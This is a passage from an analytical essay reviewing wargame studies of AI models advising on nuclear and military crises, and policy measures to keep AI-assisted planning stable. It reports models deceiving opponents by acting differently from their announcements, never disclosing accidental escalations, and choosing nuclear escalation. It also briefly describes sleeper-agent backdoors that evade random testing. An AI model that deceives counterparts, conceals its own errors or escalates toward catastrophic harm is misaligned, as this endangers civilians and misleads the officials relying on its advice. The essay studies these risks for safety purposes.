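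In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's honesty. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. All-out conventional war was 100, a single tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. This table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

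| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had said. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time, and in its reasoning it described unpredictability as an asset. Nuclear escalation seldom made an opponent back down. In an appendix, Payne counts 28 choices at 450 or above after which the opponent had another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only four.

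### What the 95 per cent counts

Articles about the experiment often say that 95 per cent of the games went nuclear. Payne gives that figure in one passage for games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and in another for games with "tactical nuclear use". Panda and Reddie repeat both claims, and League and Dawson repeat the second. Both could be correct if each result occurred in 20 of the 21 games, which is 95 per cent.

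The figure for nuclear use may be too high because it includes every action numbered 450 or above, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so some of the 20 games may have involved threats but no nuclear use.

The figure also counts a game as nuclear if a single choice reached 450, and an average game had about 31 choices. Two players picking at random from the 30 options would reach that level within ten turns in about 99 per cent of games. At most about one in nine of the models' choices were at that level. The appendix shows 28 such choices, and even if both sides had reached 450 on the last turn of every game, that would add only 42, making 70 out of about 650.

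Some escalation was accidental. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, after it had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, once, in a scenario where both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

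When a model's escalation was unintended, the game told it so and prompted it to consider saying so, but no model ever told its opponent. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Deadlines and failed forecasts

Nine of the games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models and had a median highest action of 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, reached at least 450 in every one, and had a median highest action of 900. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but two of six with a deadline.

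Payne concludes that a model which looks safe when it has plenty of time may become dangerous when it is about to lose. That is a good reason to test models under time pressure, but the deadline may not be the only cause of the change. He used different scenarios for the games with deadlines and the open-ended games, and the scenarios with deadlines also encouraged nuclear action more strongly. In one, he told the model that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the text. A cleaner test would add a deadline to one of the open-ended scenarios and change nothing else.

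On average, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne's main text presents these as results from open-ended games, but they seem to include the games with deadlines as well. The table in his appendix is labelled as covering the whole tournament, and its roughly 650 forecasts are consistent with two for each of the 329 turns.

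It is also hard to say whether an 85-point error is small, because 85 points is nearly the whole distance from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but less than the single step from several tactical strikes to a threat against cities.

Payne gives no separate error figures for games with deadlines, so the evidence that forecasting collapsed in them comes from individual cases. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Israel's analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they relied on the fact that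 Egypt's earlier military exercises had ended peacefully.

### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. In about 650 choices, no model used any of them, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

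The rules may be a simpler explanation. Whichever side chose the lower number lost ground, so a concession usually brought defeat closer. Short of surrender, the two sides could not end the game by agreement, and an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities could win it. In the open-ended scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack elsewhere.

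Real governments make concessions largely because both sides can gain by avoiding a war. Payne's game left out that shared gain, so it provides little evidence about whether the models would accept a reasonable settlement over the island.

### Experiments that found more restraint

League and Dawson expected escalation when they set up a game between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The game led to nuclear use only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

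League and Dawson suggest that the objective caused the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference, and they say their runs cannot settle the question.

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) found much more restraint than in his later nuclear game. He gave five models short descriptions of crises with three possible responses. Negotiating was certain to gain half a point of territory, matching the rival's move had a 50 per cent chance of gaining one point, and escalating had a 25 per cent chance of gaining two. Each response was therefore worth half a point on average. The models escalated once in over 700 valid decisions in English.

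The wording still had a large effect. In a border dispute, the models matched the rival's move 33 per cent of the time when the text described an opportunity to gain territory, and 75 per cent when it described a danger of losing it. People also tend to take more risks to avoid a loss. When Payne removed the story and gave two of the models only the mathematics, the difference between gains and losses disappeared. The models were not cautious about everything. In a story about a sports final, they chose the riskiest option 86 per cent of the time when their team was behind.

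The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 situations, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, the options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

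Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Across models, this combined share averaged 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be realistic, because countries have different nuclear policies.

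The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in at least one other. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Each question is a single decision, so the benchmark cannot show what a model would do after losing ground for ten turns.

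### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last turn of a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons against an opponent with none. Launching would win the game immediately, with no possible retaliation. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons.

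In one version, the country was already far ahead and would win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of runs in English, but in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most or all runs whatever the language.

The language Claude reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, launches occurred in 37 per cent of runs when Claude was told to reason in Japanese and in 93 per cent when it was told to reason in English. The second figure is surprising because the same prompt led to launches in only 40 per cent of runs when it included no instruction about language. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which an officer might do without much thought, therefore more than doubled the launch rate.

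Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more than English texts do. In Japanese, Claude often mentioned the moral consequences of a launch, though the prompt did not. But the effect of a language can vary between experiments. French also reduced Claude's unnecessary launches to zero, whereas in Payne's 2025 experiment the models escalated more often in French than in English.

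### One model in four games

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always doing so:

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single multiple-choice question, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns, with territory at stake | 17% of games |
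| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, often with defeat approaching | 100% of games |
| Touchent | The last turn of a game it was told to win, with no retaliation | 93–100% of answers |

Payne's figures include some threats and cover whole games, which give a model many chances to escalate. But a 2 per cent chance on each turn would add up to only about 20 per cent over 11 turns, the average length of a game with a deadline. Longer play therefore cannot explain most of the difference. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the models that almost never escalated in Payne's 2025 study, yet it threatened cities or went further in 64 per cent of its games in the 2026 study.

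These comparisons are strong evidence against a fixed tendency to escalate in every situation. The choice of model still matters within the same scenario. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities.

### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie suggest that the cause lies in the models' training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to stop a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts mostly stay unpublished. This explanation is plausible and fits the effects of language. But GPT-5.2 had learned from the same texts in all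 four rows of the table, so the differences between the rows must come at least partly from the games.

Another possible explanation is the later stage of training, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers. GPT-4-Base had not gone through this stage, and it escalated more than the other models in Rivera and colleagues' game. However, the researchers also left out its record of past actions, because the full prompt was too long for it. Payne thinks this kind of training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling out escalation altogether. Even when it launched nuclear strikes, it gave instructions to avoid cities. Payne's hypothesis mainly explains why one model held back, though Panda and Reddie describe it as an explanation of why models escalate. Outsiders cannot check the hypothesis, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

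There is more direct evidence that objectives affect escalation. In League and Dawson's game, nuclear use followed after they gave Red a goal, and Touchent told the model to win in the prompt. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) shows that models can also react strongly to the prospect of success. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o mini to rate 640 possible military interventions from 0 to 100, a hundred times each. The average score was 35. A high chance of victory added 23 points and strong public support added 26, while heavy military losses, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each subtracted about 5 to 10. An officer may therefore change such a model's advice more by telling it that victory is likely than by telling it that thousands will die.

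Chupilkin found the same two main influences in most of the other models he tried, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to intervene when victory was likely. A closing window of opportunity had little effect on GPT-4o mini. In Payne's games about rising and declining powers, by contrast, the models always reasoned about such windows, but he had told them in the instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

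Menus could also encourage escalation by suggesting nuclear options to a model that might not have thought of them. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, they proposed 40 alternatives, and only one included a nuclear element. Most were close to a listed option with conditions attached, so the menu seems to distort the answers somewhat without determining them. League and Dawson's models apparently used nuclear weapons without any menu.

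The objectives and rules of the game are the best-supported of these explanations, because the same models behave very differently under different objectives and rules. But the studies in the table also differ in length, wording and scoring, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If instructions can push a model towards escalation, they should also be able to restrain it. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by rerunning part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The game scored each action from −2 for a peace move to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original instructions, the average was 6.37.

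| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its answers less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the share of games with nuclear attacks from about six in ten to none. Telling it what experts know about escalation had much less effect.

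These are large effects for such easy changes, but Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, with ten games for each change. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered at the first threat would score well for avoiding escalation.

Reducing a model's randomness makes it choose its most likely option more often, which will not always make it more peaceful. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature. If a model gives an option probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes proportional to p^(1/T). For example, a model that has to choose between waiting and attacking, and attacks 30 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, will attack about 16 per cent of the time at 0.5. But if it attacks 70 per cent of the time at 1, it will attack about 84 per cent of the time at 0.5.

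Asking the model to consider de-escalation is more promising, but it also biases the advice. A government deciding whether to run a blockade needs to know both when firmness would work and when it would be reckless. A staff could ask separately for the case for firmness and the case against it, compare the two, and repeat the requests to see whether the answers are stable.

### An experiment to separate the causes

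League and Dawson propose a test that would take only a few hundred games. Researchers would run one scenario with one fixed version of a model in four setups, combining either a menu of moves or free-form moves with goals set by the game or chosen by the model. If goals cause the escalation, nuclear use should rise in both setups where the game sets the goals. If menus cause it, nuclear use should rise in both setups with a menu. A high rate in all four would suggest that the cause is the model itself or the scenario.

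A hundred games of each version would be enough to detect a large effect. If nuclear use occurred in 20 per cent of games in one version and 40 per cent in another, the difference would be about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Adding a deadline to half the games would also test Payne's explanation. The researchers should report accidents separately, count choices as well as games, and let the two sides end the crisis by agreement.

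To isolate the effects of training, researchers need different versions of the same model. They could compare an openly available model before and after its developers trained it on people's ratings. They could also further train copies on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and see whether those copies escalate less.

People should play Payne's game too. Experts are expensive, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gets human decisions more cheaply from the crisis simulations that American universities already run for their students. Students are a weak substitute for a cabinet, but their decisions would at least show whether people also escalate under the same rules.

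The results will need regular updating because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since Payne's games, and models' behavior has not changed in a consistent direction as they have become stronger. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, newer models resembled the experts less, and in Chupilkin's study, more sophisticated models gave more weight to a closing window of opportunity. A headquarters also adds its own instructions, documents and software to a model, any of which could change its advice, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that officers will use.

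## What could keep the competition stable?

A government can test its own planning software and limit how commanders use it without its rival's agreement. Limits that bind both sides are much harder to agree on, because neither government can see what software the other is using. The most dependable measures are therefore those that make a state safer even if its rival cheats.

### Rules for software that only gives advice

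The main American rule on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons allow commanders "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself before it is developed and again before it is fielded, with some exceptions, such as weapons that defend ships against incoming missiles. The weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially.

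The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover planning tools. It would require six approvals for a program that could fire on a coastguard ship on its own, but none for a program that advises an admiral to fire.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call for the Pentagon to close this gap. They argue that officials have paid little attention to AI advice because they presume it preserves human judgement, but that the software narrows the options before any human sees them. They propose that the Pentagon hold a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI recommended the target or the use of force, have operators review every AI-generated target, log the software's reasoning and require a legal review.

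They are right about the gap, but these remedies suit targeting better than planning. Advice to send a convoy instead of small boats may lead to shooting three weeks later, and no single engagement marks when somebody should have checked that advice. An equivalent rule for plans would require a record of which options the software offered, which assumptions about the rival they relied on, and who accepted those assumptions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also proposes extending the directive to software, but only software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so the directive would still not cover advice.

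Some rules apply to planning tools. Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, its AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. A chatbot that officers can ask about anything hardly meets that description, but the principles have no approval procedure like the one for weapons.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It does not specifically require the Pentagon to add decision support to it, but it does require all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which could cover planning tools whatever happens to the directive. But the memorandum requires that staff get the most advanced models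 "without delay", which will put testers under pressure. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement.

Congress may go further with a draft defence bill that would write the weapons reviews into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill's passage was uncertain that summer, and the Pentagon's budget request would have cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The repository would be especially useful for planning if it included bad AI advice that officers caught in time, since headquarters have few records of how often their tools are wrong.

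### Testing against an enemy who lies

Directive 3000.09 requires tests of weapons against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A planning tool needs to be tested in the same way. Testers could give it false ship positions and an outdated report on the port's crane, then have the rival's coastguard switch to fishing boats. They would check whether the plan changed sensibly and whether the software flagged conflicts between its sources. Testing against unfamiliar tactics matters as much as testing with false data. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a system that developers reward for following existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

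Passing many tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tool passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its owners can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such cases. That figure doesn't apply against an enemy, who will search for a case that makes the tool fail instead of choosing cases at random.

Sabotage is even harder to detect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in 1 in 10,000 situations, 3,000 random tests have only about a 26 per cent chance of including it. Testing is a good defence against ordinary errors, but to guard against sabotage a headquarters also has to control who can alter the model. SIPRI's researchers suggest checking information against several sources and systems, which also helps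 against automation bias.

### Time to work out what a warning means

In May 2024, China held large exercises around Taiwan shortly after the island's new president took office. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether China was sending a political message or preparing for a conflict. RSIS uses this case to argue that reasonable precautions can become part of a crisis.

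Its paper of June 2026 proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before leaders know what the warning means? For the island's owner, the answers might look like this:

| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates a commitment? | Narrows options? |
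|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall headquarters staff from leave | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| Fuel and arm the escorts in port | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Sail the escorts to the island | Yes | Partly | Some | Some |
| Announce that the convoy will go through | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Ask an ally to station bombers nearby | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Yes |

A government could turn this into a standing rule. Commanders could take the first two steps as soon as the software raised an alarm, while the other three would require a second assessment by people who had not seen the software's recommendation. The rule needs no agreement with the rival, and it protects the government from its own false alarms even if the rival has no such rule.

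However, waiting is risky, especially for a state that needs days to mobilise, and a rival that knows the length of the pause can time its attack to fall within it. Taking reversible steps during the pause and keeping its length secret both reduce this risk.

For nuclear weapons, the checks may have to come earlier, when advice is being prepared. SIPRI's researchers favour requiring several people to give authorisation at critical points, but in France, Russia and the United States a single leader can order a nuclear strike. Shanahan wants any use of generative AI to be disclosed in intelligence assessments that support nuclear options. The leader would then at least know which conclusions to question.

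### What governments have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and China's foreign ministry each published an account of the meeting, but the commitment is not binding. It was also easy to make, because few leaders would want a machine to take that decision from them. It does not cover the use of AI to produce the advice leaders act on.

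An earlier text, a 2022 United Nations working paper by France, Britain and the United States, went further by promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" covers advice, although the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan points out that the US State Department used similar language in a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

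The international meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also produced voluntary texts. According to SIPRI's researchers, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed human control in statements that include the Blueprint for Action from the Seoul meeting of September 2024. China did not endorse the blueprint, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the next meeting, in Spain in February 2026.

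Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that it remained to be seen whether later administrations would follow through on the Biden–Xi agreement. The Senate committee's draft bill would put part of that agreement into American law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill does not include another senator's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The public text of Trump's June memorandum orders work with allies on foreign AI threats but does not order talks with rivals. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage".

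Vague wording makes all these promises easier to sign but harder to enforce. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each government decides for itself what is appropriate, so a rival could hardly prove a breach. Advice is harder to define than a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international talks have not produced an agreed definition even of lethal autonomous weapons.

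### Why nobody can inspect a planning tool

Successful arms control has usually given inspectors something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

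Software has no such signature, and the staff could replace a planning model the day after an inspector examined it. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can show that nobody has altered the file, but not that headquarters is using it. The same model may also give quite different advice once an officer edits its instructions. Even with full access, inspectors could not reliably predict what it would recommend in a crisis, because methods for reading a model's inner workings are still too immature.

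Openness would also make a government more vulnerable. A rival with a copy of the island owner's planning tool could run the convoy problem a thousand times, learn which routes the tool tends to recommend, and look for traps just beyond its planning depth. Missile counts carry less risk because counting a missile does not make it much easier to shoot down. Even a government with entirely peaceful intentions would have good reason to refuse to open its planning tool to a rival.

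Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Many governments and companies do biological research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. The same is true of planning software. For example, a program that schedules a navy's supply ships could also schedule a shipping company's fleet.

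One proposal is to monitor the computing power that armed forces use, because chips are physical and inspectors can count them. This depends on the hypothesis that military systems become more dangerous as they use more computing power, which its proponents say researchers still have to test. The hypothesis looks doubtful for planning, where ten times the computing power may let a system look only one step further ahead. A government could also evade the monitoring by moving the work to commercial data centres.

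Even Americans cannot easily check their government's compliance with the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review. A Chinese official would have even less reason to trust these reviews.

### Hotlines, notices and shared games

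Rivals can still exchange information that each wants the other to have. A hotline is most useful after an accident. If one side's software sends a robotic boat into a coastguard ship, that side's government wants the other to know quickly that nobody ordered the collision. In Payne's nuclear games, no model reported an accidental escalation to its opponent, so a named person should be responsible for reporting accidents to the other side.

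The other side may not believe a government's message that its software malfunctioned. Fujimoto and Benz cite the argument that governments normally clear up misunderstandings by presenting evidence, but may be unable to explain why an AI system failed or guarantee that it won't fail again. The message would be more convincing if the government also pulled back its other boats, because an attacker would be reluctant to do that.

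Advance notice of launches and exercises can help prevent false alarms. In 1995 Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was an attack. It was a research rocket, and Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Modern warning software could match notices with detections automatically. This would not help against deception. Egypt announced an exercise before it attacked in 1973, so analysts should treat a notice as one piece of evidence and keep watching.

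Joint wargames could show each side how its precautions look to the other. Shanahan recommends talks at official, semi-official and unofficial levels. Experts from both countries could use such meetings to play through a fictional blockade with publicly available models, so neither side would have to reveal its own tools. The players might hide how their governments would really behave, but they could still learn, for example, that one side considers extra tanker aircraft routine while the other sees them as the start of an air campaign.

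### Sharing the tests but not the tools

A government can tell its rival how it tests planning software without handing over the software. For example, it could publish a set of invented crises in which a sensor fails, two reports conflict or an announced exercise begins, along with a method for scoring false alarms. The rival could run the tests in private and keep the results secret. The government could not verify this testing, but it would not need to, because the rival has its own reasons for wanting fewer false alarms. The government benefits too, since fewer false alarms make the rival less likely to strike first.

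The official American testing methods could be a starting point. The June memorandum requires officials to submit these methods for review "prior to publication, where appropriate", so the government could release some and keep others classified.

Tests for accidents and misunderstandings are safer to share than tests for deception. A test that shows which decoys fool American software would help a rival design decoys, and a test that helps the rival recognise false data would weaken the sharing government's own deceptions. The two kinds of test overlap, however, because software trained to detect a faulty sensor may also get better at detecting a fake convoy. A government would have to decide whether making a rival less prone to false alarms is worth the risk of making it harder to deceive.

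### Does restraint concede an advantage?

Many officials and analysts think caution is the greater danger. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. Fujimoto and Benz also report critics' view that arms control can expose a state's weaknesses, or even make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power.

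The argument for adopting AI early to learn from using it is strong for drones, which are used in combat every day. It is weaker for strategic advice, because a government that adopts an untested AI adviser for crises may wait years for a crisis to learn from. CSIS itself wants the United States to gain experience in exercises and systematically evaluate how the software fails. That is compatible with most measures a state can take alone. Testing planning software against deception, for example, concedes little to an enemy and lets the state find faults that the enemy would otherwise find first.

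Faster warning can also strengthen deterrence, as RSIS accepts. A rival is less likely to attempt a surprise landing if it expects the defender to notice the ferries a week earlier and reinforce the garrison. But the defending government can spend some of the extra time checking the evidence and still start preparing earlier than before.

Restraint can slow a military down without making it much safer. If a navy tests a scheduling tool for a year while its rival introduces a similar one in a month, it unloads its ships more slowly for most of that year and gains little safety, because officers can easily check a schedule. Advice on whether to fire first is much harder to check, and a mistake could start a war, so a far longer delay is justified.
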